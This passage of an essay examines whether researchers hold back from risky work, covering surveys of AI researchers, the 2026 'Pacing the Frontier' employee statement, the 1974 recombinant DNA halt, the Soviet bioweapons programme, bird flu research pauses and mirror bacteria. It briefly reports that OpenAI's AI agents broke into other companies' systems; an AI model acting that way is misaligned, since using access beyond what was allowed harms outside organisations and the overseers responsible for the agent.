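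Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading AI researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how to govern it, and academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier developers that it would lead to explosive growth. On this question at least, the people closest to the work seem more worried, the reverse of what Nathan and Hyams observed.

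*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) deals more directly with developers' own conduct. It surveyed about 250 AI researchers on building AI that has experiences of its own. On average, they disagreed that developers should never build such systems and, less strongly, that developers should actively try to avoid building them. They agreed that developers should implement safeguards now. Members of the public leaned towards having governments discourage the technology, while the researchers leaned against this. People who build a technology apparently find it easier to accept precautions than to refrain from building it, though this survey concerned only one kind of AI.

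### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

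This is a request for the ability to slow down later. No signatory promised to stop anything, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text doesn't call for a pause. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was less careful, describing staff as urging the government to slow development.

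The signatories' comments show a range of opinion that a count of signatures would miss. On the list that *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied on the first day, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

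Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate what share of staff had signed by that evening. The blogger thezvi quotes Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

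These shares are rough because the staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the Google signatories work outside its AI laboratory, DeepMind. They are also first-day figures, and the total had risen to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The share among senior researchers was probably much higher, since the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division all signed. Still, no plausible correction would raise 4% to a majority of staff, and the list does not show what staff who did not sign think.

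Signing also required little defiance, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so some employees evidently saw a risk in signing openly.

The March 2023 letter went much further and called for a pause of at least six months. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Company leaders did sign another statement that year, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no restrictions. Critics quoted in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) objected that such leaders had the power to pause and did not need to ask for it.

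Company employees seem more likely to support a statement when it demands less. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, called the 2026 statement "softpedaling" and wanted it to mention an option to stop. thezvi agreed with him on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have greatly reduced the number of signatures. If so, the organisers chose a text that more people could sign, and the signature count measures support for its mildest reading.

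### Worried people who carry on

Some of the signatories do the work they are worried about. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Anthropic's base models, commented that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. Continuing his work is consistent with that comment, since he wants an ability to slow down that doesn't exist yet and didn't promise to stop before it does. A conditional cooperator would do the same, but someone who would never stop could also write that comment.

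Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, asked current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they stay. According to the Czech SMARTmania report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, but said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews and admitted that its sample overrepresented people from safety teams.

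Nanda's reason differs from the replacement argument, because safety research may do good whoever builds the system. Senior managers rely on something closer to that argument. According to Yeni Akit's Turkish report *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said these managers see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make things worse. Two rival companies can both believe this, as both countries can in Tan's model of preemption.

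Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the usual label for the companies' position, a prisoner's dilemma. But the signatories who fear losing control of AI are mostly describing a stag hunt, because they would want to hold back if everyone else did. Geoffrey Irving, who disputed the prisoner's dilemma label at the FAR.AI event, also thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could just stop. A few people do act alone. Jacob Coxon, who signed in July as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives".

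### Whether researchers know what their colleagues think

Researchers who object to a project may still take part if they don't know that most of their colleagues object too. In a group of twenty, for example, fourteen might each be willing to refuse a project if they expected at least ten others to refuse. If each of the fourteen believes that only five colleagues share the worry, none of them refuses. If they learn the true number, all fourteen can refuse, even though nobody's opinion of the project has changed.

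Nathan and Hyams found hints of such a misjudgement. Their interviewees had detailed views on governance but tended to present themselves as exceptions among colleagues who did not care. One said that most people doing technical AI research would oppose any governance of it. Nathan and Hyams leave open whether scientists care more than they admit to one another, or whether the interviewees were right about their colleagues and people with strong views were more willing to be interviewed. To distinguish these explanations, a survey would have to ask a representative group of scientists for their own views and for a guess at everyone else's.

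Some organisers of open letters try to correct the misjudgement directly. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused government officials of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" for a similar reason. He hoped it would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in every laboratory, and in both China and the United States, could see that the others also thought a slowdown was necessary.

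A vaguely worded letter can do only part of this. Employees learn from it that many colleagues want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it or what they would need to see first. A letter that few people sign could discourage those who had assumed they were in the majority. No letter restrains the six researchers in the example who never shared the worry.

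## Case histories: recombinant DNA, the Soviet weapons programme and bird flu

In July 1974 eleven scientists in the United States asked their own field to stop some of its most promising experiments, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Several of the eleven were giving something up, because they would otherwise have been among the first to do those experiments. The episode became the standard example of scientists governing themselves. It looks less reassuring beside a secret Soviet weapons programme that was growing in the same years and a dispute over bird flu research that began in 2011, which the US government has still not settled.

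### The recombinant DNA halt

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s, laboratories at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) learned to make it and to have bacteria copy it. Scientists heard about this work at a small conference in June 1973, and some worried that a new combination might be dangerous. They wrote to the heads of the US academies of science and medicine, asking them to study the hazard and consider guidelines (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*), but they did not yet ask anyone to stop the work.

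That request came a year later from a committee under Paul Berg, whose Stanford laboratory had done some of the first joining experiments. The Berg letter asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them, and to think carefully before trying a third kind. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of the field, to prepare guidelines. Nobody had come to harm, and most scientists thought direct harm unlikely. Berg later recalled that no data showed a risk or ruled one out. He accepted that the halt would postpone some worthwhile experiments and might end them.

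The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After three days the participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They agreed that some experiments, including those with DNA from dangerous pathogens, should still not be done. NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976. The original halt had lasted seven months, and Sundaram writes that researchers kept to it "as far as it is possible to know".

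Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. The most important signatures on the letter also came from people who might otherwise have gone ahead. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had led the work on copying recombinant DNA in bacteria, both signed. James Watson signed too, though by the time of Asilomar he wanted the halt lifted altogether. If the organisers had waited until everyone had formed a firm view, he might not have signed.

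Nearly all of these laboratories depended on public grants, which gave those who controlled the grants leverage over researchers. The Berg letter carried no penalty, but anyone who ignored it would soon be asking the same colleagues to approve their next grant application. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to comply.

The halt also lasted only seven months, and I think people underrate how much this helped. Nobody had to give up the discoveries they were pursuing, because these could still be made after the meeting ended. A delay shared by every laboratory need not change which one finishes first. A researcher who cheated would have gained a few months' lead and risked their reputation.

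Finally, the letter described the experiments precisely enough for a biologist and their colleagues to tell whether a planned experiment was covered. This left little room for the lenient interpretations that could weaken a vaguer agreement.

All of these conditions were present at once, so the case cannot show which mattered most. Events after 1976 give a hint, because some of the conditions had changed by then.

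### Breaches and criticisms

By early 1977 teams at UCSF and Harvard were racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, a step towards producing the human hormone in bacteria. The UCSF researchers used a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but that the NIH director had not yet certified, as the guidelines required. They said they had misunderstood the procedure. When they learned of the mistake they stopped, destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. They still announced their success that spring. The public heard about the breach only in September, from the news pages of *Science*, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in November.

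The danger was probably negligible, since NIH certified the same carrier that summer. The episode gives mixed evidence about restraint. A team in the middle of a race threw away results because a funder's rule required it, and most moratoria have not achieved that much. But the rule had no end date, the prize was large, and the breach took about half a year to become public in a field where everybody knew everybody, so other small breaches may never have come out.

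A more deliberate breach followed in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH withdrew some of his grants, so it could punish a researcher for work done abroad, at least afterwards. It had much less power over companies such as Genentech, which worked with investors' money.

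Critics of Asilomar object mainly to who was there. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of non-practising lawyers and one bioethicist, along with a few journalists under an effective embargo. She asks whether the scientists were trying to head off stricter regulation from outside. They may well have been, and that motive probably strengthened the halt. If a single reckless experiment could have led Congress to restrict the whole field, every laboratory had a selfish reason to make sure the others showed restraint.

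The people able to do the work were also the ones deciding how safe it was for everyone else. The first serious challenge to this arrangement came in July 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council let them proceed the next year, after a panel of residents had reviewed the evidence and asked for extra precautions. The residents reached much the same conclusion as the biologists, which is some evidence against the idea that scientists had to decide the question themselves because outsiders would not understand it.

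The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". They left biological warfare, gene therapy and the purposes of the research off the agenda. This is a fair criticism, but I doubt that a wider meeting would have agreed on anything in three days. Biologists could settle which experiments needed which kind of laboratory, but not whether people should alter human genes or what to do about a government that wanted weapons. The narrow agenda also helped make the halt clear enough for researchers to keep to it.

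### The Soviet weapons programme

The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. The United States had renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling them, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and worked on weapons alongside the existing military laboratories. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting, which a few Soviet scientists had attended.

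Some of the pressure for the expansion came from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. Soviet biology had suffered for decades from political interference, and weapons work was a way to get it money. Researchers in both countries depended on the state for funds, but the American funder used that dependence to slow down some of the work, while the Soviet one used it to speed up weapons work.

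Outsiders had little chance of finding out. The convention set up no inspections. It allows work on dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, and an institute that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for years against biological weapons. After the Soviet collapse, he led the team that visited the city and showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin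 acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

The most important early evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. Under the disagreement model, somebody among the tens of thousands of staff should have decided much earlier that the world ought to know. But the model assumes that each person is able to act alone, and a police state can prevent that. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more could expect prison if they talked.

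Suppose that in 1975 a Western scientist thought there was a 50% chance that a secret Soviet programme existed, and a 10% chance that such a programme, if it existed, would be exposed within ten years. Ten years without exposure should then have lowered her estimate from 50% to 47%. The good behaviour of American and British molecular biologists should not have lowered it, because they would have behaved the same way whether or not Biopreparat existed.

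The restraint of recombinant DNA researchers made accidents in their own laboratories less likely, which was its main purpose. It offered no protection against a secret weapons programme, and the field published most of its results openly, which presumably helped Soviet researchers too.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. If his superiors shared his earlier belief, the two countries were partly in a stag hunt, and inspections in the 1970s might have given both a reason to hold back. I'm not confident of this, because some Soviet officials may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and it would have suited them to believe that the Americans were cheating.

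### Bird flu and the researchers' own pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams finished studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the studies without the details that would let others repeat the work.

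On 30 December Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, and two other NIH leaders defended the research in the *Washington Post* under the title "A flu risk worth taking". Three weeks later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them.

Three halts on this kind of research have followed one another since then.

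| Halt | Who imposed it | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Their own work on making H5N1 more transmissible | A year, though they had planned 60 days |
| October 2014 | US government | Federal money for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years and two months |
| May 2025 | US president, by executive order | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |

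No breach of the first pause has come to light. Like the 1974 halt, it was short, covered work that few groups could do, and was signed by the researchers most likely to go ahead. But it began after the disputed studies were complete. In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government, which had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish, granted one in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June, seven months before the pause ended.

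The pause therefore reduced the chance of a laboratory accident for a year, but it could not undo the two publications. The Berg committee had acted before anyone did the experiments it was worried about.

In January 2013 the researchers declared their pause over for countries that had settled their safety rules, and advised teams with US funding to wait for the US rules. The US government imposed its own halt in October 2014, after a summer of accidents in federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. NIH stopped about twenty projects and later let roughly half of them resume. The government lifted the halt in December 2017, when the US health department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. Laboratories funded by other governments or private donors were free to continue throughout.

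### Preparedness against accident and misuse

Supporters of the research argue that a pandemic is more likely to arise naturally than from a laboratory. Fauci made this argument in a 2012 article, writing that staying ahead of a natural pandemic was a main reason to do experiments that might look risky, and that "the benefits of such experiments and the resulting knowledge outweigh the risks". Researchers who know which changes make a virus spread more easily can watch for those changes in birds and start on vaccines earlier.

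In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson goes through this article line by line. He writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now and is not a neutral witness. He objects that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the studies began, and that the government commissioned a large risk assessment only after the controversy started. He also says virologists have never predicted a pandemic; the next one after the bird flu dispute came from a coronavirus.

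The complaint about timing seems right to me. The complaint about prediction is weaker than it sounds, because the research could speed up a vaccine for a bird flu pandemic without helping anyone predict that the next pandemic would be bird flu. Still, someone who justifies an experiment by its benefits should be able to identify some, rather than appeal to preparedness in general.

Much of the disagreement depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that natural flu pandemics occur with a 2% chance each year and kill 10 million people, which is 200,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that ten laboratories each have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic of the same size, which adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. The research is then worth doing only if it reduces deaths in natural pandemics by more than 0.5%. I don't know how anyone would establish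 whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, and reasonable virologists could hold either view.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks also depends on how many laboratories take part. The tenth laboratory adds as much accident risk as the first, in addition to any risk of misuse, but probably much less knowledge, so a person could support one such programme and oppose nine more.

Wain-Hobson also says that the article in the *Washington Post* silenced the field, because no virologist could speak freely once the people who ran NIH had taken a position. He offers no evidence that any particular person kept quiet, and plenty of scientists criticised the studies in public. But the mechanism is plausible, because a funder with the power to enforce a moratorium can also discourage scientists from calling for one.

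### The 2025 order and the policy of July 2026

The US government adopted policies on risky biological research in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and merged them into one in May 2024, according to an NIH notice to researchers. The merged policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order pausing federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful) and calling for a replacement policy.

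Within two days of the order, NIH withdrew its rules under the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June 2025 it announced that it would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend other such projects. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, according to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the University of Minnesota's guidance page for its researchers, but they took more than fourteen months.

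The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research with a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, a new independent board must first conclude that the ban does not cover it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

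The American Society for Microbiology raised the familiar objection about preparedness, warning that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see money go into safer facilities and training. Infectious disease experts raised similar concerns in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). But Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and reads it as ruling out experiments like those of 2011.

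Even if a ban like this is wise, its wording may make it hard to sustain. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that it is too vague and could confuse the rules further, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The ban's scope depends largely on whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote adds that people should weigh these against any benefit for vaccines and treatments. Two careful virologists could disagree about that balance. Wain-Hobson sees an advantage in the broad wording, because no list can cover everything biologists might try. He has a point, but the researchers who observed the 1974 halt had a much clearer idea of what they had agreed not to do.

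The U.S. Government policy also starts from the researcher's own judgement. The lead scientist on every proposal must state in writing whether the work falls under the definitions, and the most optimistic scientists are the most likely to say that it does not. As checks, the university must certify the statement, the funding agency must review it, and the new board may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. A false statement can cost a researcher or a university up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences.

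Those penalties are far heavier than any the Berg committee could impose. They will probably also deter some scientists from useful work that the policy permits, because a scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise that a project has unexpectedly crossed the line, and the line is hard to see.

Coverage is wider than in 2014 but still incomplete. A university that receives any federal money for life sciences must now assess all such research on its premises and report the privately funded part that meets either definition. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so could count against later applications. Officials acknowledge in the policy that stopping the work nationwide would take new legislation. Abroad, they can refuse funds and urge other governments to follow, but any well-funded foreign laboratory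 could still continue the work.

In mid-November 2026 it was still unclear when the policy would take full effect. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, until 17 November, and another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps the flagged projects paused until the agency has its own requirements in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed NIH's guidance as pending. By then, some researchers had waited a year and a half under a suspension that the order's timetable implied would last about four months.

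NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October. The recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted about fifty years, with many revisions, while the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens lasted a day at most. The older rules may have lasted longer partly because NIH kept loosening them as experience suggested that the work was safer than people had feared, whereas nobody has had comparable reassurance about enhanced flu viruses.

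### How far three cases can be trusted

Historians are more likely to write about a moratorium if somebody breaks it. Suppose researchers kept thirty moratoria and broke ten. If historians describe half of the broken ones but only a tenth of the others, readers will know of five failures and three successes, and will think that moratoria usually fail even though three quarters of them held. Some successes leave no record, such as when a researcher drops an idea after talking with a colleague.

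Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction by hiding breaches. Until 1989, most observers could have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, despite some suspicion about Sverdlovsk. A moratorium may have no known breaches because none occurred or because nobody looked for them. We can be more confident about the 1974 halt than about most others, because so few people could have broken it and they would have had difficulty publishing the results. But Sundaram's qualification, "as far as it is possible to know", applies to any claim that a halt held.

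Asilomar is famous because scientists like the story. People have called for an "Asilomar moment" in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI, and Sundaram thinks that treating it as the ideal shows how little anyone understands about good self-governance. It was also an easy test in one respect, because the feared hazard turned out to be small. The case shows that researchers complied, but not that their compliance prevented a disaster. To show that, someone would need to know what the deferred experiments would have done.

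The cases can still refute general claims, since one counterexample is enough. The 1974 halt shows that competing scientists can hold back, and Biopreparat shows that a signed treaty does not guarantee restraint. The order of events within a case can also rule out explanations. The bird flu pause cannot have kept the disputed methods secret, because the journals published them while it was in force. But three cases are too few to yield a success rate, and a fourth that looks like one of them may turn out differently.

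Better evidence would require recording moratoria when they begin. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance, partly so that disappointing results do not disappear. A similar register of moratoria, listing the date, the work covered and the people who agreed, would make it possible to count those that nobody broke. It would not include private decisions or secret weapons programmes.

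## Case history: mirror bacteria, a halt called before the technology exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* arguing that nobody should create mirror organisms, which nobody yet knows how to make. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away. This group had far more time than the Berg committee, which acted when the experiments were already within reach, or the bird flu researchers, who paused after finishing the disputed experiments. Because the case is recent, a register of moratoria could record it from its first day.

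### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. Drug developers are interested in these mirror-image versions because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system reacts to them only mildly.

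A mirror organism would be a living, reproducing cell with all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, since it works in small steps and would have to reverse them all at once.

Adamala and colleagues focused on mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack them either. The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They described their analysis as uncertain, and most of them had initially doubted that the risk was serious.

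They also doubted that any safeguard would be enough. High-security laboratories still have accidents, and once somebody had made a mirror bacterium that could live only in the laboratory, others might make one without that limitation. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans. They found few benefits to weigh against these risks. Mirror bacteria might help to manufacture mirror molecules, but chemists have other ways of making those.

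The balance of risks and benefits is much easier to judge here than in the bird flu dispute, where both were plausible and hard to measure. If creating a mirror bacterium had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would still be about 800,000 deaths, a very large loss to risk for a more convenient way to make certain drugs.

Michael Imperiale, who served on the US biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, proposed a set of questions for weighing such research at a workshop in September 2025. According to the workshop proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Gerald Epstein of the research organisation RAND objected that weighing was not enough if the research could credibly end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify the research if it clearly carried that risk. Whether it does remains uncertain,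 and some critics doubt it. One group of scientists proposed that immune systems might recognise the sugars on a mirror bacterium's surface, which would make it less dangerous than experiments with isolated mirror proteins suggest.

### Researchers who gave up their own goal

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. Other authors had also had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. The article, like the Berg letter, therefore had authors who might otherwise have gone ahead with the research.

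A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted in the slides for Smith (2025), *Opening remarks*, had already warned that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". The letter urged anyone planning to make such life to consider this in detail before starting. No one published a thorough assessment for 32 years. The delay did little harm because mirror life was so difficult to make, but it suggests that a published warning is not enough to make a field investigate a danger.

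Adamala later said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making such cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. This is encouraging, but mostly a promise about the future, since nobody can make a mirror organism yet. So far, researchers have given up a long-term project, and some may have lost years of preparation, but none has had to give up a nearly finished result while a rival was six months behind.

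### Funders and international bodies

Several US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Spanish news site ECOticias names the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy among those refusing. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, has taken the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

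Scientists at a 2025 conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed an entreaty against mirror life. In June nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where many felt that self-regulation was not enough. In July the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium in a draft report. Researchers met again in Manchester in September to discuss the technologies that might lead to a mirror organism, and the National Academies held their workshop in Washington at the end of that month. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, pointed out that nobody had a means of enforcing a global moratorium.

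In February 2026 the World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, which explains the risks and directs governments to WHO's existing guidance on dual-use research. On 9 March, in *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called on countries to act together, perhaps through a dedicated global forum, and to agree on red lines well before anyone could make a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations on where to set those limits and who should enforce them. Its co-chairs include Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, and Chenli Liu, who heads a research institute in Shenzhen and also signed the *Science* article.

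Much of this apparently broad agreement has a common origin. Eleven of the article's authors form the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit. The fund requested the National Academies workshop, supported the Paris and Manchester meetings, helped pay for the Arizona State workshop and provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. It is not improper for a group that fears a disaster to pay for people to discuss it, and the meetings gave critics a platform. However, ten meetings that start from the same risk assessment do not provide ten independent assessments, and many of the participants may share any error it contains.

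Some bodies worked separately. Britain's chief scientific adviser held a roundtable in January 2025 without the fund's involvement. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety recognised the potential risks of mirror bacteria and supported further discussion, but also saw value in continued work on mirror molecules for medicine. These bodies provide a stronger check on the original group, although they probably relied on much of the same evidence.

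### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone defends creating a mirror organism. Smithsonian Magazine quotes John Glass, who co-wrote the article, as saying that "pretty much everybody agrees" it would be bad. The dispute is over how far short of an organism researchers should stop.

The *Science* article would not restrict most chemistry with mirror molecules or most research on building ordinary cells from parts. It recommends preventing the creation of mirror organisms, a complete set of mirror genes, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell. A large area of research falls between these two groups, including work on a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins.

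Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, defended this area of research in *Nature*. He works on mirror molecules, including a simplified mirror ribosome, and does not propose to make a mirror organism. He thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything of either handedness that could endanger health or the environment, and he has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent it. But he considers mirror organisms "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group took nearly four years to make the longest mirror protein fragment anyone had reported, and after nine years of work on the ribosome, they were still years from finishing. Nobody can yet assemble a self-replicating cell even from natural parts.

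Zhu also thinks early restrictions would sacrifice large potential benefits. Mirror molecules might become longer-lasting drugs, store information or break down plastic, and a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for drugs. Some of the same research might produce ways to detect or destroy a mirror organism. He argues that if a danger this remote justifies a moratorium on basic research, so do many other dangers in biology, physics and computing.

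He proposes the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to make rules, and they would know more by then. The checkpoint is easy to recognise and imposes little burden in the meantime. However, it relies on a long gap between the ordinary cell and the mirror one, and nobody can be sure how long it would be. Governments might also spend that time arguing. For example, the latest US policy on dangerous pathogens came long after its deadline.

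Zhu's comparison with molecular cloning helps the other side. He writes that banning cloning long before it produced insulin would have been premature. Biologists did halt some of that work in 1974, and within about three years laboratories were racing to copy an insulin gene. A short, narrow halt can evidently leave the benefits intact. Zhu has more reason to fear restrictions with no end date, which could close down a small field as its researchers left for work that funders would support.

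Zhu's laboratory would lose a lot if the limit on research were set at the mirror ribosome, which is a reason to check his claims. But few people know the practical difficulties as well as he does, and the people who issued the warning also have reputations tied to it.

Other researchers do want to stop at the mirror ribosome, at least for now. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* makes the case for stopping there. The synthetic biologists Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, who also signed the *Science* article, wrote it with the philosopher Craig Callender and the ethicists John Evans and Gregory Kaebnick. All five oppose creating mirror bacteria, but they fear that a ban without "a clear, practicable line" could go wrong in two ways. Researchers might treat every preliminary step as permitted until the last one became almost trivial, or funders might avoid anything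 that could ever contribute to a mirror cell, which could include much of biochemistry.

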